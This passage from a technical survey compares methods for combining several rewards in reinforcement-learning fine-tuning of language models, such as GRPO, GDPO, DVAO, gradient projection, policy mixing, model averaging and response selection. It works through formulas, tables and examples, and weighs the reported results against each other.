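When a model gives up accuracy for brevity, lowering the weight on length may barely change its behavior unless the cut is large. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

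Their explanation is that the length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Giving length a smaller weight may slow the model's shift to short answers, but the model will still end up writing them unless shortening its answers makes enough of them incorrect.

GRPO's normalisation can also cancel out a weight. Suppose that all four answers to a hard question are wrong, but two are within the length limit. If the weight on length is w, the totals are w, w, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both w/2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive w, whether it is 1 or 0.01. GDPO keeps the weight in such a group because it multiplies by w after normalising. But GDPO was nearly as insensitive to the weight in this experiment, so the cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

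### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Redefining the length reward worked better than changing its weight. In the new version, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. With both weights set to 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2. A short wrong answer can't score higher than a long correct one at any positive length weight, so correctness has strict priority for each response.

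With this conditioned reward, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME under GDPO was 57.7%, compared with 53.1% under the original reward and 55.4% before training. But 12.3% of responses went over the limit, up from 0.2%. Under GRPO, the same change raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. The weights also had a more predictable effect, as lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

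A coding experiment also used the conditioned reward, along with rewards for passing tests and for running without errors. With all three rewards, GDPO and GRPO were within a percentage point of each other in the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks. GDPO's programs had fewer bugs, and fewer of its responses were too long.

### How rarity resets the weights

GDPO normalises each reward separately, which can change the balance the developer chose. If responses earn a yes/no reward with probability p, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a reward earned half the time and about 0.1 for one earned 99% of the time. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation doubles the first and multiplies the second by about ten. If the developer chose equal weights, a point of the nearly always earned reward now counts about five times as much as a point of the other.

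Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive the general formula. For a group of G responses, a small change in reward k changes a response's combined advantage A at the rate

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial r_k} = \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{G} - \frac{A_k^2}{G}\right),$$

where w_k is the written weight, σ_k is the reward's standard deviation in the group and A_k is the response's advantage on that reward alone. The bracket is there because changing one reward also shifts the group's mean and standard deviation. The effective weight is roughly w_k/σ_k, and σ_k changes from question to question and as the model learns.

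The effect is milder in small groups. A reward earned 99% of the time varies within only about 15% of groups of 16, and it has no influence in the other groups. When it does vary, usually only one response has missed it, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24.

Even so, this is enough to reverse a preference. Suppose that half of 16 responses are correct and 15 have the right format. A plain sum with equal weights gives the same score to a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format. Under GDPO, the correct answer gets 1 − 3.87 = −2.87 and the wrong one gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74, so training discourages the correct answer more strongly. To make the two scores equal again, the developer would have to give correctness about 2.1 times the weight of format, and that multiple would change whenever the proportion of correct or correctly formatted responses changed.

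Normalising separately is still useful when the rewards' raw scales are arbitrary. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without answer keys, using two rewards. One measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other measured the model's confidence in each token, on a scale that depends on its vocabulary size. When they added the two before normalising, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the update, and accuracy suffered. Normalising each reward first fixed the imbalance, but the model still degenerated after about 240 steps unless they also penalised large changes to a small set of tokens.

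### Giving less weight to rewards the model has mastered

Models tend to learn different rewards at different times. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps of tool-calling training, while the format reward improved mostly after that. Once a model has mastered a graded reward, the remaining differences between responses may be mostly noise, but GDPO enlarges them to the same scale as meaningful differences. In the paper's example, fluctuations of ±0.05 in a nearly perfect reward become advantages of ±1.41, large enough to change which response ranks first.

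Stage-aware weighting multiplies each reward's contribution by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a yes/no reward, the coefficient is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 0.1 at 99%. When the method is combined with GDPO, the standard deviations roughly cancel and leave one over the mean, so rarer successes get more weight. A point of reward then has a weight of about 2 at a success rate of 50%, 1 at 99% and 20 at 5%.

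In tests on two Qwen2.5 models, adding these weights improved overall tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. A developer can still multiply in weights for importance alongside them.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure directly how close each reward is to its maximum. If s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range, GDPO's weight w becomes

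$$\tilde{w} = w\,(1 - s)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent γ (not a discount factor here) sets how strongly training reduces the weight of a reward the model has mastered. With γ = 0.75, the multiplier is 0.59 for a reward earned half the time and 0.03 for one earned 99% of the time. After the division by the standard deviations, a point of the first reward counts nearly four times as much as a point of the second, compared with a fifth as much under plain GDPO.

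This saturation-aware method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, but it exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of the 15. In coding, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, sometimes with more bugs. Raising γ makes the model favour correctness more and brevity less, so γ is another setting the developer must choose to balance the two.

Both methods treat a reward the model nearly always earns as almost fully learned. This is reasonable for output format but would be dangerous for safety, where the last 1% of failures may matter more than everything else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't guarantee that a model keeps what it has learned.

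### Correcting the size of the update instead

Other researchers leave the written weights alone within each group and change only what GRPO divides by. Jiang and colleagues describe their method, DVAO, as weighting each reward's advantage by how much that reward varies. But this cancels the earlier division by the standard deviation:

$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \text{mean}(r_k))}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

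DVAO's numerator is the same as in GRPO with added rewards. DVAO therefore ranks the responses to a question by the same sum, with the developer's weights, and differs only in the size of the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which is smaller when rewards conflict because a gain on one offsets a loss on another. DVAO divides by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations, which conflict doesn't reduce. If two rewards have equal weighted spreads and a correlation of −0.5, DVAO's advantages are half the size of GRPO's.

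*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps GRPO's numerator, but divides it by the square root of the sum of the entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ), which falls from 2 when they agree perfectly to 1 at ρ = −0.5. Updates therefore grow when rewards conflict. Jiang and colleagues regard such large updates as a cause of instability, but Hu and colleagues consider the adjustment useful as long as the reward with the largest scale doesn't control it.

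The two methods also differ when only one reward varies, as in the group of four wrong answers. Under DVAO, the weight on length cancels out, as it does in GRPO. Under CorrGRPO, the divisor is 1, so the advantages are ±w/2, and halving the weight w halves the update.

Hu and colleagues tested their method with seven coding rewards, weighted from 0.05 for correct syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. Trained with this method, their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved an average of 51.5% of problems on four benchmarks. It solved 48.9% when trained with GDPO, 47.3% with GRPO and 47.6% before training.

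### Dropping responses on which rewards disagree

A response that is more helpful than usual but less safe may get advantages of +1 and −1, which sum to zero. In *GD2PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this cancellation a waste of training signal. The strict version of their method drops every response whose advantages have opposite signs. A milder version drops a response only if too little remains after cancellation. For example, advantages of +1.5 and −1 leave 0.5 out of a possible 2.5, or 20%, so a threshold of 80% would exclude that response. Both versions also make smaller updates for questions where they dropped many responses.

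Two models were trained with learned reward models for usefulness and harmlessness, and the same reward models were used to score the results. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the average score was 5.43 with GRPO, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the strict filter. For a smaller Llama model, all three averages were between 5.76 and 5.81.

However, the strict filter drops the responses for which the weights matter most. If a response is better than average on both rewards, any positive weights will make it more likely. The weights determine whether a response becomes more or less likely only when it is above average on one reward and below average on the other. The filter therefore makes the developer's choice of weights matter much less, which helps if the model can improve on both rewards at once but not if it has to choose between them.

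### When easy objectives drive out a hard one

Training on a weighted sum can lower one of its components, even without normalisation. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem, and correctness, brevity and clarity each have a weight of 1. Two answers are correct but long and unclear, so each scores 1. Three are wrong but short and clear, so each scores 2. The other five score 0. The average is 0.8, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If six of the ten answers are later wrong but short and clear, and two are still correct, the average rises to 1.4. The correct answers are now below average, so training with the same weights makes them less likely. Correctness would need a weight above 1.5 to prevent this.

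Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, turn this into a general rule. For a small update of size η, the change in the average of reward r_m is approximately

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m] \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where s is the combined score and the covariance is an average over prompts. A reward rises if responses that score well on it also tend to score well overall, and falls if they tend to score badly. In the example, the covariance for correctness is +0.04 at first and −0.08 later.

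One study defines cross-objective interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another improves. It tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, four of which work on gradients rather than rewards, and one new method. Across three small models trained on mathematics problems, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. Eighteen of those 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, so the same weights can be harmless for one model and harmful for another.

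To check that combining the objectives had lowered accuracy, Lu and Jiang also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when it trained on all three objectives. The damage was worse in summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and the share of the content they covered fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Their faithfulness to the source improved, but a four-token summary has little room for errors.

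The covariance rule explains only some of these declines. In a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and did fall. But on the mathematics problems and the summaries, negative covariances were rare, even though accuracy and coverage fell from their peaks. The rule predicts the effect of a single small training step, so it can miss declines that develop over hundreds of steps.

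Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final math accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so choosing that target in effect meant choosing a different balance. COVER also didn't prevent the summaries from collapsing.

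### Collapse under length penalties

Rewards for brevity can ruin a model's reasoning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and several kinds of length reward. Training collapsed with all eight methods that varied the reward for a wrong answer continuously with its length. Responses became very short, and accuracy dropped sharply. Only one of six runs collapsed when the length reward applied to correct answers alone or depended on a simple threshold.

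One of the collapsed methods gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.3 times the share of the token limit that the response used. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 561. In another series, even a weight of 0.01 on the length of wrong answers led to collapse. That series is harder to interpret because its printed formula favours longer wrong answers, while the paper's explanation assumes it favours shorter ones.

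A tiny penalty can have a large effect because its weight vanishes when every answer in a group is wrong. Length is then the only thing that differs, and GRPO's division enlarges the difference to full size. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9, so Lee and colleagues are wrong to claim that the advantages grow without limit as the responses become similar in length. But the pressure to shorten responses never fades, so a difference of ten tokens can eventually matter as much as a difference of a thousand did at the start. A threshold avoids this, because once every response is short enough, they all earn the same length reward. That may be why NVIDIA's models didn't collapse in the same way, though they too earned a length reward for wrong answers.

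Rewarding brevity only in correct answers isn't always enough. With a continuous bonus of this kind, one run finished with 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens per response, while a second run with a different random start fell to 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens. The division has the same effect when every answer in a group is correct.

The researchers' remedy keeps the correct-only bonus and measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers. The developer sets a tolerance for lost accuracy, here 2 percentage points, and training adjusts the weight on brevity. The weight rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and falls by 5% at a time when accuracy drops by more than the tolerance. The resulting model scored 88.4% with 2,134 tokens per response, although its accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

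### Where the tests disagree

Most of these methods perform best in the papers that introduced them, but the rankings don't hold up well in other experiments. Wang and colleagues compared several of them on a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, with rewards for correctness and brevity. The table shows averages over four mathematics tests, from two or three training runs per method.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
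|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| GD2PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| Stage-aware weights (SAW) | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware weights | 49.9% | 856 |

The two most accurate trained models also wrote much longer responses than the next three, so part of their lead comes from a different balance between accuracy and brevity. GRPO also produced long responses but had the lowest accuracy. The 2.5-point lead over stage-aware weights is close to the variation between runs.

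Results differ most for GDPO. It beat GRPO by 9 points in this comparison and by 6 on AIME in NVIDIA's test of its smallest model. But when Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for accuracy and length, GDPO averaged 13.4% accuracy, compared with 39.0% for plain summing and 42.2% for DVAO. A version that normalised each reward separately but left out GDPO's final rescaling across the batch reached 38.8%, so the rescaling, which NVIDIA had added for stability, seems to have caused the low accuracy in their setting. In Hu and colleagues' coding tests, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models.

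The reward a model masters first also differs between papers. In NVIDIA's mathematics runs it was length, and in He and colleagues' tool-calling runs it was correctness. A fixed correction for "easy" rewards would therefore help in one setting and hurt in the other.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and rewards that a program computes. The results may not transfer to RLHF with learned reward models. Those models rarely give tied scores, so different responses in a group of 16 would seldom get identical advantages, even if a developer added the scores before normalizing them. Dividing by the standard deviation would still change the weights, though.

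## Can training avoid merging the rewards into one number?

Normalising each reward separately still produces a single advantage for each response. Other methods keep the rewards apart for longer and instead combine gradients, the predictions of several policies, or the parameters of several trained models. A developer can also give one model the desired balance as an input, or use a selector to choose among its responses. None of these methods requires the policy to learn from one fixed total, but the user still gets a single response, so the objectives have to be balanced at some stage.

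### Combining gradients

The gradient of a reward is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the reward fastest. A small step in any direction changes the reward in proportion to the dot product of that direction with the gradient. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step along either one then lowers the other reward.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient for helpfulness is (4, 0) and the gradient for safety is (−1, 1), so their dot product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4. Their sum, (3, 1), raises helpfulness but lowers safety. LPPG-RL enforces priorities by projecting only one gradient, which protects the other reward. Projecting both removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Helpfulness becomes (2, 2), safety becomes (0, 1), and their sum, (2, 3), raises both rewards. The table gives the change in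 each reward per unit of step size.

| Update | Direction | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | +12 | −2 |
| Project both | (2, 3) | +8 | +1 |
| Protect helpfulness | (4, 1) | +16 | −3 |
| Protect safety | (1, 3) | +4 | +2 |

Projecting both gradients gives the same direction as adding 1.25 times the helpfulness gradient to 3 times the safety gradient. Projection is therefore a weighted sum too, but the algorithm recalculates the weights at every step from the gradients' lengths and the angle between them. Projection can't help when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because every step that raises one reward then lowers the other.

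#### RACO

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply this idea without training reward models. Their method, RACO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

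This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own log ratio in place of a reward score. RACO computes one such loss, and one gradient, for each objective. It adds the gradients using the user's weights, then adds a correction in favour of the objective that the weighted sum improves least. The correction could otherwise favour an objective that the user cares little about, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at that objective's weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, correction shares of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2.

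Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, training can settle only at points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. The correction may change which of these points training reaches, but the user's weights still determine where the points are.

The tests compared RACO with plain weighted DPO and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward models. One task was to summarise Reddit posts well and briefly, and in 60% of the training pairs the better summary was longer. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama-3.1-8B on quality, but only RACO also improved it on brevity. The tests measured improvement on each objective by how strongly the model favoured the winning summary in held-out pairs. When the two objectives disagree about a pair, any gain on one is an equal loss on the other by this measure, so RACO's gain on both must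 come from pairs on which they agree.

RACO also did better when judge models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness. To test safety, GPT-5.1 was told to put harmlessness first and compared RACO's responses with those of the two rival methods for four models. RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons when helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weights, and between 53% and 77% when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8.

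RACO needs preference labels for every objective and a gradient for every loss. The developer must also tune the size of the correction, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 times the length of the weighted gradient, depending on the model.

#### ORPG

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines gradients in ordinary reinforcement learning. When two gradients conflict, it projects both, or only the less important one if the designer has set a priority. When they agree, it reduces the influence of the longer one. For example, if one gradient is four times as long as the other, a plain sum gives it four times the influence. ORPG moves the update part of the way towards a version in which that ratio is 2, the square root of 4. In the main experiments, it moves the update at most a quarter of the way.

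The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for usefulness and harmlessness. The table shows average scores on three sets of prompts.

| Training | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| ORPG without rebalancing of agreeing gradients | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| ORPG without projection | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Full ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

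Most of the gain came from rebalancing gradients that did not conflict. In the two versions without rebalancing, the gradients never conflicted, so both versions performed the same calculation, and the small gap between them is variation between runs. Helpfulness and safety may therefore conflict less during training than people often assume, at least for this model and these prompts. The reward models that guided training also produced the final scores, so part of the gain could come from the model exploiting their errors.

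In a second experiment, on mathematics, correctness had priority over staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model reached 65.5% accuracy with 3,165 tokens per response. ORPG raised accuracy to 66.7% and shortened responses to 2,554 tokens, while GRPO shortened them to 1,568 but lowered accuracy to 60.7%. A plain sum of the separate gradients was nearly as accurate as ORPG, at 66.0%. Unlike GRPO, all the versions with separate gradients compared lengths only among correct answers, which probably explains most of the lead over GRPO. When responses had to stop at 2,048 tokens, GRPO solved 51.1% of problems and ORPG 47.0%.

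The mathematics run took 175 GPU-hours, and each update needs a full gradient for every reward. Fang and colleagues gave both rewards a weight of 1 and, for usefulness and harmlessness, first put the scores on a common scale. Multiplying a reward by a constant scales its gradient, so these choices still affect the update, although ORPG reduces the effect.

### Mixing policies

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that merging rewards makes objectives compete within each update, producing a compromise that serves none of them well. Its method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy per reward and one "negative" policy that imitates responses failing on any reward. To write each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens) and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's logits.

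Adding logits multiplies probabilities. Suppose a response can begin only with an answer or a refusal. The helpfulness policy gives the answer a probability of 80%, and the safety policy gives it 30%. If we ignore the negative policy, equal mixing weights give the answer a probability of 57%. Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety raise it to 72%, and swapping those weights lowers it to 40%.

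These weights do the same job as weights on rewards. In the idealised RLHF solution, the best policy for reward R_k is proportional to π_ref exp(R_k/β). If the mixing weights α_k sum to one, then

$$\prod_k \left[\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R_k/\beta}\right]^{\alpha_k} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \alpha_k R_k\right),$$

which is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. Liang and colleagues derive PRISM from such a sum, with an extra penalty for failures. In theory, then, mixing policies doesn't avoid a weighted sum, but it does let someone choose the weights after training. The equation holds for whole responses, and mixing token by token only approximates it.

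The policies share one network, except for a short learned prefix for each. Every positive policy updates the shared parameters, so the rewards can still conflict there. The mixed policy also generates the training responses, so the developer needs some mixing weights from the start.

PRISM scored higher overall than GRPO and GDPO on science questions for all three models tested, using rewards for a correct answer and the right format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it led by 18 points, mostly because of format. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of responses had the right format with PRISM, compared with at most 28% with the other two methods, while accuracy was 33% compared with at most 31%. The paper reports a lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match the individual scores. Correcting that average reduces the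 lead to about 2.6 points. For Qwen2.5-3B, the lead was 0.6 points. PRISM also scored slightly higher than the other methods on both usefulness and harmlessness, again according to the reward models used in training.

Changing the mixing weights after training had the intended effect on a test of tool calling. The researchers gave one of three policies a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25 each. Accuracy, correct format and length of reasoning were each highest when the matching policy had the largest weight. In one example, when a user asked for two cinema tickets, the model with most weight on correctness called the tool that buys tickets. With most weight on format, it made a well-formatted call to a tool that looks up show times.

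Memory use and computation grow with the number of policies, but running the policies in parallel kept the delay small. A response took 2.12 seconds with three rewards, compared with 2.01 seconds for a single policy. Liang and colleagues set the mixing weights by hand and leave open how to adapt them to different users.

### Averaging trained models

In 2023, Rame, Couairon and colleagues, in *Rewarded soups*, proposed averaging the parameters of models trained on different rewards. The models start from the same copy, and each trains on a single reward. The averaged model has parameters

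$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i,$$

where the coefficients λ_i sum to one and set the balance. This is cheap at use, because the result is a single ordinary model. Two rewards need only two training runs, whereas the usual approach needs a run for every balance that someone might want.

Averaging two networks isn't guaranteed to give a useful one. The method relies on the hypothesis that the averaged network scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the two networks' scores. If one network scores (0.9, 0.3) on two rewards and the other scores (0.4, 0.8), the averaged network should score at least (0.65, 0.55). Rame and colleagues found this in their experiments, and think it happens because networks with the same pretraining stay close together in parameter space.

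They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using one reward model that favored complete summaries and another that favored factual ones. Varying the averaging coefficient gave nearly the same trade-offs as many separate training runs on weighted rewards. On a measure of distance from ideal scores, where lower is better, averaging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the separate runs.

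Later results show that averaging can fail when the models have moved further apart. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, merged a model specialized in mathematics with one specialized in code. As the code model's share rose, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%. When they merged a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly, the merged model mostly did one or the other, regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

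Both problems eased when each expert's training data was 70% its own material and 30% the other's. These experiments used supervised training on examples, so mixing the data may not help models trained on rewards. Someone also has to set the mixture before training, a choice that averaging was meant to postpone. Kim and colleagues automate part of this choice by searching for the merge with the highest average score across objectives, which gives a point on each normalised test equal weight.

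*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model made by merging three experts after reinforcement learning, one each for following instructions, calling functions and general requests. The developers trained each expert with GRPO on its own reward. Training one model on all the rewards together had repeatedly made it worse at following strict instructions while improving it on the other tasks. The developers chose the merge settings by grid search, so the test scores used in the search determined the balance between the experts.

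### Giving the balance to the model as an input

One model can also learn to follow a balance between objectives that is given in its prompt. *Merge and Guide* (2025) treats this as one of three ways to control several objectives, alongside merging models and mixing predictions during generation. For example, a developer could put "helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3" in a training prompt, score the response with those weights, and vary the weights from prompt to prompt. After training, anyone who can edit the prompt can choose the balance.

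This approach needs only one model and one response per request, so it takes less compute to run than PRISM. But training has to cover the balances people will ask for, and the model has to learn what the numbers mean. The effect of a 0.7 weight on helpfulness still depends on the units of both rewards. Chen and colleagues point out that such methods usually rely on weighted sums or explicit reward models, and don't deal directly with conflicts between objectives.

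The balance can also be described in words, for example in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that asks for frank but cautious advice. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* that this may fail for complex preferences that people find hard to put into words. The robot experiments by Nauman and colleagues show that training with varied weights can improve performance, but they are weak evidence about language models that receive instructions, because the robots received exact numbers.

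### Choosing among responses

People often recognise a good response more easily than they can describe one. A system can therefore write several responses and let a person or a scoring program choose between them. Gans proves that this method is better than training on one fixed set of weights if the right weights are uncertain, training is strong enough and the selector is ideal.

Suppose a model can give response A, which scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, or response B, which scores 0.5 and 0.9. A developer trains with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, so A's combined score is 0.75 and B's is 0.62. If A and B were equally likely before training and β is 0.05, the idealised solution gives A 93% of the time. A user with the opposite weights would score A at 0.55 and B at 0.78, but would rarely see B. If this user asked for eight responses, the chance of B appearing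 at least once would be only 44%, whereas it would be nearly 100% without this training.

Gans's ideal selector knows the user's weights and finds the best of all the responses the model could give, but a real selector sees only a few. If a good response has a 1% chance under the original model, eight attempts will include it only about 8% of the time, whereas training could make it common. Gans also proves that RLHF can't reduce expected quality if the objective is fixed and the reward measures it correctly. He therefore recommends building preferences into training when they are stable or when selection takes a lot of resources, and using a stronger KL penalty when preferences might change.

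Selection also leaves more work to users. Gans cites a study in which an AI system gave radiologists well-calibrated probabilities, but they often overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. He suggests that a simpler display, such as a few risk categories, could reduce that work without changing how the model is trained.

#### Training for a useful spread

Takakura and colleagues train a model to produce responses that give a selector a useful choice. In their simplest example, a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One user's reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other's is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. Training on an equally weighted sum of the two rewards leads the model to answer 0.5 every time. If a selector can pick the better of two responses for each user, the best model instead spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1.

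| Model | Average reward, one response | Average reward, best of two |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With more responses to choose from, the best model puts more of its answers near the two ends. To train for this, the researchers change only the reward in GRPO. They replace it with an estimate of how much the selected response would improve if the model gave a particular response slightly more often.

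In one experiment, one reward favoured responses of about 50 tokens and the other favoured about 150. Ordinary GRPO produced medium-length responses that suited neither reward, while the new method produced both short and long ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained an early open chatbot for helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger reward models scored its responses. The new method gave better trade-offs than training on a weighted sum when the system picked the best of four responses for one criterion or the other, but it did no better when the system gave only one response.

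This approach requires several responses per request and a selector to choose among them. The training objective still combines the results for each user or criterion, either by a weighted sum or by taking the worst result. In a weighted sum, the weights determine which kinds of response the model produces often enough for a selector to find. Takakura and colleagues note that users can make the final choice themselves, in which case nobody has to specify how much of one reward is worth giving up for another when making that choice.

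### Who can see and change the balance?

An update needs no exchange rate between objectives only if it improves all of them. Once the model reaches the Pareto front, no such update exists, and from then on these methods differ mainly in who makes the trade-off and when.

| What the method combines | Where the balance enters | How someone can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Weights, reward scales and the rule for conflicts | Train again |
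| Policies' predictions | Mixing weights | Change them for each request |
| Models' parameters | Averaging coefficients and any data mixture | Average again |
| Nothing; the balance is an input | The prompt | Edit the prompt |
| Responses from one model | Training weights and the selector | Use another selector |

Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-off before training makes it less transparent. Mixing weights and averaging coefficients are a few numbers that anyone with access can read and test. Gradient methods are harder to inspect because the effective weights change at every step. A developer could record these weights, but would still have to work out how thousands of small adjustments affected the final model.

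However, if users control PRISM's mixing weights, they can misuse them, for example by setting the safety weight to zero. To guarantee a minimum level of safety, a developer would have to limit the range of weights, and would then be deciding part of the trade-off between rewards for every user.
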